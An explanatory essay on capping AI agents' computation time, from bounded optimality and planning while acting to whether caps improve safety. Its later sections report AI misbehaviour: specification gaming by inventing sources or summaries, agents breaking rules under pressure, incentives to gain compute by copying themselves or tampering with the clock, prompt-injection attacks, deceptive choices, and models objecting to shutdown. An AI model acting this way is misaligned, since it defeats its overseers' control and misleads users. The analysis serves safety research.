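With no time limit, the best program would read the studies in full. But that program returns nothing if the laboratory stops it after thirty minutes, whereas reading the abstracts would have taken twelve. Similarly, in the three-procedure example, the seven-second procedure has returned nothing at six seconds, while the five-second one has finished. Russell and Subramanian's theorem for known deadlines therefore supports running the best procedure that finishes in time rather than stopping a better but slower one early.

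A more flexible program could answer from the studies it had read when it reached the limit, about three quarters of the total. But if it started with the oldest, it would miss the newest, which matter most here. A program built for the limit would spread its effort over all the studies. Aggarwal and Welleck found a similar difference between language models trained to reason to a stated length and models whose reasoning is cut off.

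The assistant should therefore know its time limit. If it doesn't, it could follow the doubling schedule, in which each run is twice as long as the one before. This loses at most a factor of 4 in time. For example, if the first run took one minute, the next four would finish after 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes. An assistant stopped at thirty minutes would have to return the result of the eight-minute run that finished at minute 15.

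Telling a system its limit is not enough, though. The models in Fan and colleagues' exams were given their token budgets and still used many tokens on questions they could not solve. The designer also has to train and test the system at the limits it will face, since the best program for a forty-minute limit may be the worst for a thirty-minute one.

### Who holds the clock

Operating systems normally limit programs from outside. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that for an ordinary computer process, termination is just an event, never a decision to weigh. An external time limit works even when the program is stuck, but it may stop the program at a bad moment. Having the program track its own running time can avoid this, though the program may then fail to stop.

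In Russell and Subramanian's simple machine, the procedures only recommend actions. The machine stores the best recommendation and carries it out at the deadline, so a slow procedure can't prevent an answer. This works only if the machine gets a signal at the deadline. If the assistant needs two minutes to write up its findings, an outside clock could warn it after 28 minutes and stop it after 30.

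A system with several stages may need more than one limit, so that no stage can use up the whole budget. The agent in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) has separate limits on the number of states its planner may examine in a search, the number of supporting actions it may add to a plan at once, and the number of execution decisions per turn. But Dean and Boddy's work on deliberation scheduling showed that the best division of time depends on the problems and on the total time available, so fixed shares will waste some of it.

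### Something to return

The guideline lookup is a poor answer, but it gives the assistant something to return early. Suppose the user is equally likely to interrupt at any moment in the thirty minutes. Reading the abstracts alone is then worth 0.7 × 18/30 = 0.42. Looking up the guideline first is worth

0.4 × 12/30 + 0.7 × 15/30 = 0.51

If nobody interrupts, both programs reach a quality of 0.7, and the lookup uses three minutes that would otherwise be idle. For this reason, Russell and Subramanian recommended "default behaviours of graded sophistication" based on their results for random deadlines.

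Guardian, an older medical program that monitored patients and diagnosed faults, already worked this way. *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Lesser, 1993) describes how it started with a group containing every known fault and a default action for that group. Each test led to a smaller group with a more specific action. Whenever time ran out, Guardian recommended the action for the smallest group it had reached.

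Defaults are also useful when reasoning fails. In the system that Dahal and colleagues tested at Meta, if the controller's reasoning produces nothing usable, the dispatcher assigns one worker to the original problem instead of stalling.

For some tasks, no quick default is acceptable. Garvey and Lesser describe imprecise computation, which divides a task into a mandatory part that must run to completion and an optional part that improves the result. For the assistant, checking whether a journal has retracted any of the main studies might be mandatory. The designer should reserve time for the mandatory parts first, and the assistant should decline a task if its mandatory part doesn't fit under the cap.

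The answer should also explain why the work stopped. The planner in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* reports that there is no plan only after examining every state it can reach. If its budget runs out first, it reports that instead. Likewise, "no study contradicts the dose" is a different finding from "a thirty-minute search found no study that contradicts the dose".

### Preparing responses in advance

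A system with little time to reason can use reasoning done earlier. This is called compilation, and Russell and Wefald make it central to the design of agents with limited resources in their book. Furcy (1999), summarising the book's second chapter, describes four execution architectures, or ways of getting from knowledge to a decision.

The least compiled architecture works out the state of the world, predicts the results of each action, evaluates those results and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The most compiled one stores rules that link situations directly to actions. Of the two in between, one looks for actions that achieve a stored goal, and the other stores the value of each action in each kind of situation. For example, if the assistant finds that a preliminary version of a study disagrees with the published one, it could reason about why they differ and how a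 mistake would affect patients, or apply a stored rule to use the published version.

Russell (1989) proposes in *Execution Architectures and Compilation* that a system able to learn, use and convert all these kinds of knowledge could be more competent, efficient and flexible at once. Converting knowledge into a faster form may change the system's behaviour slightly, because the faster form only has to be approximately equivalent to the original.

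As the thinking budget shrinks, the best system relies more on stored responses and less on reasoning. Suppose an assistant must answer a question that depends on six equally important judgements. It can make each one in ten minutes by reasoning, or in one minute by applying a less reliable stored rule.

| Time available | Judgements by reasoning | Judgements by stored rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 6 | 0 |
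| 30 minutes | 2 | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 1 | 5 |
| 6 minutes | 0 | 6 |

Stored rules use memory, and finding the right one takes time. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a case allow more than a million possible situations. *Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams* (2013), a 1993 conference paper later put online, reduces this burden with trees that examine one fact at a time and stop as soon as the evidence justifies a decision. *The Compilation of Decision Models* (2013), which dates from 1989, treats the choice between storing and computing as a decision in its own right and includes hardware among the costs. It criticises earlier work for making that choice ad hoc.

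Compiled knowledge is also harder to update. If a regulator changes the standard for a reliable trial, an agent that reasons from first principles needs one new fact, but an agent with stored rules may need many new rules. Furcy's summary of the book's opening chapter lists speed of adaptation, decision quality and decision speed among the things a good design must balance. A general system therefore needs to be able to reason even under a tight cap, or at least have time between tasks to revise its rules.

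The system can treat the stored response as a default and reason further only when that seems worthwhile. In *Planning Using Multiple Execution Architectures*, Ogasawara and Russell (1993) describe a controller that compares the value of more planning with the utility of carrying out the current default plan. Their examples involve an autonomous underwater vehicle.

### Assumptions that a general agent breaks

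Russell and Subramanian's theorems assume that each problem is a separate episode. Suppose the assistant could spend five minutes indexing the laboratory's papers and save ten minutes on every later question. A program that is best for one question at a time would never do this. The designer could give the assistant a separate budget for such work, but the theorems don't cover how large it should be.

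They also assume known running times and qualities. A general assistant will often get a question unlike any it has seen, and in the TRIAGE tests, language models predicted their own token use badly. Garvey and Lesser list three things that make poor predictions tolerable: noticing early that a method is running late, reusing its partial results in a faster method, and having a quick fallback. If the assistant skipped the guideline lookup at the start, it would have to abandon a slow review by the 27th minute to leave time for the lookup.

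A fixed cap makes the assumption about deadlines easier to satisfy, because the designer chooses the latest stopping time. Users may still interrupt early, and some deadlines, such as a library's closing time, are outside the designer's control.

The assumption that computing has no outside effects fits worst. Russell and Subramanian's procedures recommend actions but do not perform them. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) similarly models a computation as changing only the state of the agent's planning. The drifting drone that Lin and colleagues describe violates this assumption. Language-model agents violate it more thoroughly, since they may edit a file or send a message between reasoning steps.

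### Acting before the plan is complete

One response is to finish planning before doing anything. Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993, put online in 2013) call this a precursor model in *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making*. It keeps the agent from starting on a plan that turns out not to work, but it may leave too little time to carry out a good one. In a recurrent model, the agent keeps planning while it acts.

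*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent must reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes.

- A train leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22. There is a 20 per cent chance that the agent will then need a ten-minute bus ride, which would make it late. Completing this plan takes 8 minutes of computing.
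- A taxi takes 22 minutes, including the phone call. Paying takes either 1 minute or 10, with equal probability. Completing this plan takes either 4 or 8 minutes of computing, also with equal probability.

An agent that must complete a plan before acting will miss the train. The taxi works only if both the planning and the payment are quick, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

An agent that can act earlier should work on the taxi plan for four minutes. If this produces a plan that will succeed, it calls the taxi. Otherwise it catches the train and works out the rest on board. Its chance of success is

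0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85

This advantage depends on what the cap measures. Thinking on the train causes no delay, but it still uses computation. The plan may need 12 minutes of computing, four for the taxi and eight for the train. If the cap allowed only ten, the agent should ignore the taxi plan and take the train, for a 0.8 chance of success. A cap on elapsed time encourages an agent to act early and think on the way, which would gain it no extra thinking under a cap on tokens.

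Elboher and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. They also prove that if the agent knows how late it can start the unplanned part of each plan, at least one best policy delays every real action for as long as it safely can. Delay helps because each action rules out plans that begin differently. The last safe moment can still come early, as when the assistant needs to order a paper that takes twenty minutes to arrive. The proof also assumes that the agent knows how long its actions take, so a real agent should leave some margin.

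Researchers tested several methods on simulated problems based on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. When moves took little time, most methods usually succeeded. When moves took longer, methods that had to complete a plan before acting did much worse than methods that could act while planning. One simple approach chose computations as usual and took a real action only when waiting would make the next computation useless. It succeeded slightly less often than the best methods but ran orders of magnitude faster. The speed matters because a planner might have to choose between computing and acting every few hundred steps.

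### When to commit to an action

Bad estimates are more dangerous once an agent can act on them. In *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) note that a wrong choice about where to search wastes only a little effort, while a wrong action can ruin the plan. Because a planner's estimates may be far off early in a search, Coles and colleagues added the value of information to the model. An agent should act now only if acting raises its chance of success and no further computation would be worth doing first.

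Calculating this exactly takes too long, so their planner uses a simpler rule. It takes an action if two conditions hold:

1. The estimated chance of success from acting now exceeds the chance from waiting by a set margin. They tried margins of 0.025, 0.1 and 0.25.
2. The planner has already examined at least ten possible continuations of plans that start with that action.

If an action looks promising but the planner has not explored it enough, the planner temporarily searches only plans that begin with that action. For the assistant, this would mean looking into what a request to a study's authors would involve before sending it.

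Coles and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated factory with one, two or three robots, and varied how many planning steps it could take per second. With a slow processor, starting to act before the plan was complete solved many more problems than planning everything first. Both versions used the same underlying planner, so the comparison isolates the effect of acting early. The advantage shrank as the processor got faster, and they expect it could reverse, because a planner with time to finish gains nothing by risking an early mistake. In a set of office-delivery problems, nearly every version solved nearly every problem.

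These models count every failure as equally bad, whether the agent never left home or ended up stranded at the wrong terminal, which is an important limitation for an agent under a cap. Suppose reaching the right terminal is worth 1, staying at home is worth 0 and being stranded is worth −h. If the taxi plan fails, taking the train is worth 0.8 − 0.2h, so the agent should stay at home if h exceeds 4.

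### Stopping halfway through a series of actions

Suppose the laboratory also asks the assistant to convert 600 patients' weights in a shared database from pounds to kilograms. Each record takes two seconds, so the job takes 20 minutes. The assistant has spent 15 minutes on the guideline and the abstracts, and has 15 left.

If it starts anyway, the cap will stop it after 450 records. Three quarters of the weights, which everyone knew were in pounds, will then be in kilograms, and unless something marks them, nobody will be sure which. A patient who weighs 70 kilograms may still have a recorded weight of 154. Anyone who reads that as kilograms and calculates the dose by weight will prescribe 2.2 times the correct dose.

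An agent that stops reasoning early is usually no worse off than before, except for the time it used. But a series of actions can make things worse until the last step makes them better, so its performance profile may fall below the starting point before it rises. Storing the best answer so far, the usual remedy for a falling profile, doesn't help here because the agent can't return the world to an earlier state by storing a record of it.

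Before it starts, the assistant should therefore compare the time left with the time needed to finish. If that time is uncertain, the threshold from the ventilator decision applies, and starting is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing exceeds h / (h + b), where h is now the harm of stopping halfway and b is the benefit of finishing. If a half-converted database does nine times as much harm as a complete conversion does good, the assistant should start only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of finishing.

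Being able to undo the work lowers the risk. Suppose the conversion will take either 10 or 25 minutes, and the assistant will learn which after five. If it takes 10, the assistant can finish. If it takes 25, the assistant can spend the next five minutes reversing its changes and have five minutes left. When undoing work takes as long as doing it, an agent must start undoing no later than halfway through its time.

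It is often better to make an interruption harmless. The assistant could convert a copy of the database and replace the original in a single step at the end. Database designers call such an all-or-nothing change a transaction. Other actions, such as sending an email, can't be prepared on a copy first, and Foster warns that the effects of agents' actions may be impossible to undo. Before taking those actions, the assistant should normally run the checks that could show they are a mistake.

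It also helps to divide the work into steps that each produce something usable. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent for engineering simulations that develops a plan with a human engineer and starts work only when the engineer approves it. The plan is divided into stages, each with a defined product, and the stages into smaller steps. The engineer can catch a wrong choice of model before the agent has built many steps on it. The research assistant could similarly convert the records in batches of 30, at one minute per batch, and mark each batch when it is finished.

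Whoever continues the work needs to know exactly where it stopped. The planner in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) receives the current time, the completed and ongoing actions, and the remaining work. It is instructed to plan only future work and to treat equipment as occupied until the current action finishes. An agent that reaches its cap could leave the same kind of record, without which its successor might convert some of the weights twice.

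If the cap halts thinking and acting at the same instant, it can interrupt the steps that would make stopping safe, so the designer should reserve enough time to reach a safe stopping point from anywhere in the task. With one-minute batches, that is one minute plus the time to write the record. With a single unmarked series of 600 changes, it could be up to ten minutes, because the agent might have to finish or undo the work from halfway. The stopping routine should also be compiled, because it has to run when the agent has no time left to think.

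## Whether a cap on thinking makes an agent safer

An agent that always stops cleanly at its cap can still do harm before reaching it. Whether the cap reduces that harm depends on what the agent would have done with more time.

### Milder plans

A stated goal rarely captures everything its author wants. A company that tells an agent to reduce customer complaints, for example, probably doesn't want it to delete the complaints page. The more plans an agent examines, the more likely it is to find one that scores very well on the stated goal but does something the author doesn't want. A cap on thinking limits how many plans the agent can examine.

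The essay *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers a price on thinking instead of a fixed limit, and illustrates it with a ticket machine. Each ticket costs c and shows a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one. If the best so far is x, the next ticket beats it with probability 1 − x, and the average improvement is then half of 1 − x. The expected gain is therefore (1 − x)² / 2, and the player should stop once this is no more than c, which means when

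x ≥ 1 − √(2c)

The player maximises their total payoff by taking the first ticket above a set level, as one of Simon's satisficers would. If the tickets are plans and c is the utility lost by thinking of and assessing each one, an agent that maximises utility will settle for a fairly good plan.

Suppose that the top 0.1% of plans score so well only because they exploit a mistake in the goal. If there is no penalty for thinking, the agent keeps looking until it finds one. The table shows what happens with penalties of different sizes.

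| Price per plan | Lowest score the agent accepts | Average number of plans examined | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.25% |

These figures assume that the agent examines plans in random order, but a capable agent starts with the most promising ones. If training has taught it to think of the harmful plan first, it may choose that plan however heavily thinking is penalized. Compilation similarly gives an agent competence that a run-time cap can't limit.

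The penalty for computation is also part of the goal, so the agent may find a way around it, such as moving its computation to a machine where the penalty doesn't apply. The essay suggests that mildness could give some protection, because an agent that takes the first acceptable plan is less likely to discover the loophole. But the risk accumulates over many decisions. If the agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding the loophole at each decision, the chance that it has found it is 39 per cent after 100 decisions and 92 per cent after 500. Once it has found the loophole, it can think without penalty, so it has no reason to be mild and its behaviour may change abruptly. According to the essay, a simple version of the idea is unlikely to produce stable mildness.

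In practice, a penalty on computing would probably apply to carrying out plans as well as choosing them. This might lead an agent to switch itself off when it had nothing more to gain, which could be useful. The penalty would also favour simple plans, which can be drastic, such as deleting a full inbox because that takes less computing than sorting it.

### Limits instead of alignment

Limits also have a more practical justification. If nobody learns in time how to give extremely capable systems the right goals, developers could still build systems that are strong in some areas and too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. Operators would use each system in an area they understood well enough to notice trouble early and interrupt the system. In 2019, Eric Drexler made a related case for developing AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources,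 instead of as a single agent with broad goals.

A cap on thinking is only a small part of such a design. AlphaFold is very useful, and it could not take over anything because it only predicts the shapes of proteins. Running it for ten more hours would not make it able to deceive its operators. A general system capped at thirty minutes might be able to deceive its operators in five. Capped services can also be combined. If 30 services with half an hour each pass their results along a chain, they have 15 hours of computing in total, and the chain may do things that no single service could.

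### The wrong goal

A bounded-optimal agent still maximises its score. A cap on thinking only reduces the number of programs it could be running, and the highest-scoring program that remains may be worse for people than the one it replaces.

Suppose a scoring system rewards reports for citing sources but doesn't check that the sources exist. Writing an honest report takes 40 minutes and scores 0.95, while inventing the sources takes two minutes and scores 0.9. Without a cap, the highest-scoring program writes the honest report, but a 30-minute cap leaves too little time for that, so the highest-scoring program under the cap invents its sources.

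*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested how often language models exploit flaws of this kind. In one of its eight settings, a model has to summarise several articles, but one article's file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format of the summaries. The model games the task if it makes up a summary for the empty file. In another setting, the model can meet a sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

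All six models tested at different effort levels gamed the tasks more at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. This is some evidence in favour of caps. But the two Claude models gamed the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it, and every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. Training had a clearer effect, and a cap on thinking does not undo it. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the tasks between 32 and 170 per cent more often than the version it came from.

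### Skipping the safety checks

Checking a plan for side effects takes time, and losing that time hurts an agent's work more under a tight cap. Suppose the quality of the work after t minutes is 1 − exp(−0.1t). A three-minute check has a 2 per cent chance of preventing damage of 5 units, so it is worth 0.1. If the agent has 30 minutes, the check lowers the quality of its work by only 0.02, and the agent should run it. If it has six minutes, the check lowers quality by 0.19, and the agent should skip it. The check is worth running only if the agent has more than about 12.5 minutes.

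The tight cap makes damage more likely even though this agent weighs the damage correctly. An agent whose goal leaves out the damage would skip the check even with unlimited time. The designer can avoid both problems by making the check mandatory and reserving time for it.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, use the term "agentic pressure" for the tension that arises when an agent can't finish its task within the rules. They list time limits and step budgets among its sources. In a preliminary study, they had language-model agents plan trips under constraints such as a budget and rules about rooms. The agents broke more constraints when the task took more than fifty steps without feedback, and when their tools sometimes failed. They also report that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline in compliance, because models construct justifications for breaking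 the rules.

The preliminary study made tasks longer and less reliable but did not tighten a time limit, so it is only indirect evidence about caps. An agent may also break more rules in a long task simply because it loses track of them. As one remedy, Jiang and Tang suggest keeping signals of pressure away from the part of the system that makes decisions, but an agent plans better if it knows its time limit. A designer might therefore tell the scheduler how much time is left but withhold this from the component that judges whether an action is allowed.

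### A reason to get more computing time

If the medical research assistant is capped at thirty minutes, ten more minutes would let it read the studies in full and raise the quality of its answer from 0.7 to 0.9. An assistant that maximises quality therefore has a reason to get the extra time by any means that lowers quality by less than 0.2. It could ask the user, which is harmless, but it could also start a second copy of itself, pass some of the reading to another model or tamper with the clock.

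The incentive is strongest when the cap is tight. With a cap of forty minutes, this assistant would gain nothing from extra time, because it has no better procedure to run.

Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality assumes a fixed machine M, so no action can make M faster. In their theorems about known and random deadlines, the procedures can't act on the world, and nothing the machine does can postpone the deadline. An agent that meets these conditions can't gain more time to compute.

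But the general definition puts no such limits on the environment. The machine M that must report whether the total of ten million numbers is even has time to read only a million of them, so it can only guess. Suppose the environment contains 20 other machines with access to the list, and exchanging messages with them takes very little time. A program on M could have each of them add up half a million numbers, then combine the replies and report the right answer in time. M would still run at its old speed and keep to its limit, but the best program would now be one that recruits other machines.

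A cap meant to prevent this must therefore count the computation an agent causes elsewhere. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out that it is hard to specify which computation should count. The agent should be responsible for work it delegates to another program, but presumably not for all the thinking people do in the future. Cutting off its access to other machines is easier to define but makes the agent less useful.

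### Gambling with other people's losses

An agent that is about to run out of a resource may take risks that its owner would not. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when their budget reaches zero. The budget here is accumulated reward, such as money, and not computing time. After an outcome with reward R, it changes from b to

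b + max(−b, R)

so the agent can never lose more than it has.

In the paper's example, an assistant gains or loses points of a user's satisfaction, and the conversation ends if satisfaction reaches zero. A moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extreme answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. The user is better off with the moderate answer. But if satisfaction is at 10 and only one reply remains, the assistant can lose at most 10 with either answer. The moderate answer is then worth 8 to the assistant and the extreme one 9, so it gives the extreme one.

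Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing, because the assistant can still lose only 10 points. The designer has to reward a safe alternative instead. Asking for more detail always gains the assistant 1 point, and raising that reward above 9 would make asking the best choice.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the effect depends on both the budget and the number of decisions left. Under their conditions, an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest average reward. An agent with a small budget tends to gamble when few decisions remain. When many remain, it tends to be too cautious, because running out of budget would mean missing all the later rewards.

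They also tried a coin game on several language models. The player starts with $1 and each round can take a sure $1 or a coin toss that wins or loses $10. Over three rounds, starting with the toss averages $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the sure dollar, but over ten rounds the sure dollar is the better start. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 chose the toss when told to think as much as they needed, and the sure dollar when told to think as little as possible. Less thinking led to the safer choice because the models no longer accounted for being able to ignore most of the loss. The test was informal, and the prompt told the models to maximise their expected returns.

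A cap on computing could also make an agent less safe. An agent with little time to plan may consider only the next few decisions, and in this model a short horizon makes gambling attractive. An agent may also ignore what happens after it reaches its cap, and then it has no reason to avoid damage that appears later. To correct this, its score has to include that damage in full.

### Agents that modify themselves

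In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself if it judges each change by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this is no longer true if the agent makes small mistakes.

They call an agent an ε-optimizer if the expected value of its choice is never more than ε below that of the best one. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so the most it can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ). If it can rewrite itself, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as high as

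min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

This happens because the agent discounts later losses. Measured from the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ. An agent that tolerates mistakes of size ε may therefore accept a change that does enormous damage far enough in the future.

For example, let γ be 0.99 and ε be 0.01, so the agent can expect at most 100. The possible loss is 0.027 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500. After about 916 steps it reaches 100, so the agent could lose everything.

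Tětek and colleagues find no such growth in agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount rates, though the loss can still be large. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 2 out of 100 if the agent's utility for each step is off by up to 0.01, and 99.5 if its probabilities are off by up to 0.01 at each step.

These are limits on what could happen, not forecasts. The model assumes that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any step, that rewriting has no other effects on the world, and that nobody can correct the agent. It also defines bounded rationality by the size of the agent's mistakes, not by how much the agent computes. A cap on thinking may well cause optimisation mistakes, the kind that can grow in this model, but nothing guarantees that they stay below a fixed ε.

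In this model, an operator could take the useful precaution of restoring the original program every 100 steps, which would keep the possible loss below 0.03 with the numbers above.

### Longer thinking and attacks

Thinking for longer can help a language model resist manipulation. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In some tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another test, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions. Most attacks succeeded less often as the models thought longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. A little thinking sometimes helped the attacker, possibly because the model needed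 some computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

More thinking did not reliably help the model resist requests for harmful information, where the rules are less clear and attackers could often find a wording that did not obviously break them. Zaremba and colleagues also tried an attack that aims to make the model think less. A tight cap on thinking could have some of the same effect.

Later studies add two conditions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also become more robust with more thinking, but that the effect reverses if the attacker can see the reasoning. A longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to write something it should have kept out of its answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra thinking helps most in models that are already robust, so it is a poor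 substitute for safety training.

### Refusal, honesty and shutdown

Most of a model's thinking seems to make little difference to whether it refuses a request. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave four open models thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first token of its thinking, could predict whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 per cent.

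They then cut chains of thought at various points and had the model write eight answers from each. If q is the share of answers that refuse, 4q(1 − q) measures how divided the answers are, from 0 when they all agree to 1 when they are evenly split. After a fifth of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2 (a model that refuses 95 per cent of the time scores 0.19). By the theory's standard, the remaining four fifths had very little value for the decision whether to refuse, and a cap that removed them would rarely change the outcome.

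Turning thinking on or off made more difference, but did not make any model better at both tasks. With thinking on, three of the four tended to comply with more requests, including harmful ones, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more, including harmless ones. A cap could therefore make one model safer and another less safe.

Longer thinking had a more consistent effect on honesty in a study by Google DeepMind researchers. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option, such as whether to correct a manager who has praised you for a colleague's work. Being honest meant losing something, such as a pay rise. Models chose the honest option more often when they reasoned first, and generally more often still when they reasoned for longer.

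The arguments in the reasoning do not fully explain this. When another model read the reasoning without its conclusion, it recognised 97 per cent of the cases that ended in honesty but only 53 per cent of those that ended in deception, which is close to chance. Deceptive choices were also easier to reverse by rewording the question or adding noise to the model's internal state. Yuan and colleagues suggest that thinking disturbs the model until it settles on its more stable answer, which in these models is usually the honest one. If so, longer thinking might make a model more deceptive when its more stable answer is the deceptive one. The study measured what models recommended, not whether they lied.

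Gema and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. They asked models questions such as whether the model would mind being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 per cent. The share rose from 72 to 76 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Most other safety questions showed no clear trend. Claude often added that it was unsure whether its preference was real. A multiple-choice answer is also weak evidence of what a model would do to prevent being unplugged.

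### Erratic failures

A cap might also affect whether a model fails in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, as one would expect if it steadily pursued a wrong goal, and mostly variance if its wrong answer changes each time. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even across attempts at the same question.

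This result does not by itself support caps, because giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of variance. The two results are compatible if a model tends to write more when it is already confused. In that case, unusually long reasoning is a useful warning sign, but cutting it short would not remove the confusion.

### What a guarantee would have to prove

A developer could try to prove a system safe by capping it at N operations per task and showing that it would need more than N to cause serious harm. The proof would have to cover the particular system, including everything it learned in training, because the claim can't be true of every program. For any harmful plan short enough to store, some program already contains the plan and can produce it with almost no computation, just as some program in Halpern and Pass's prime number example stores the right answer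 and prints it.

The guarantee would also have to cover computation on other machines, by copies of the system and in earlier tasks. An agent that can leave notes for itself could work on a single plan across 100 thirty-minute tasks, for a total of 50 hours. The developer would have to show that the agent can't alter the count, that enough time always remains for safety checks, and that the world is in an acceptable state whenever the cap takes effect.

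A small risk per task can add up to a large one over many tasks. If each task has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a million tasks is 63 per cent. If the system can change itself between tasks, the risk per task may also change.

The effect of a cap also depends on its units. A limit in seconds allows more computation when hardware improves, and a limit in operations allows more capable behaviour when someone finds a better algorithm.

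Finally, the cap has to leave enough computation for useful work, so it can prevent only harm that takes more computation than that work. Suppose analysing a clinical trial takes 100 times as many operations as writing a convincing fraudulent email. Any cap that allows the analysis also allows the email, so safety has to come from the system's goals, its training or limits on what it can send.

Without such a proof, developers have to rely on tests. Gema and colleagues recommend testing models across the full range of reasoning lengths, not only with short reasoning. The Claude models' results in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study suggest that the shortest lengths need testing too.
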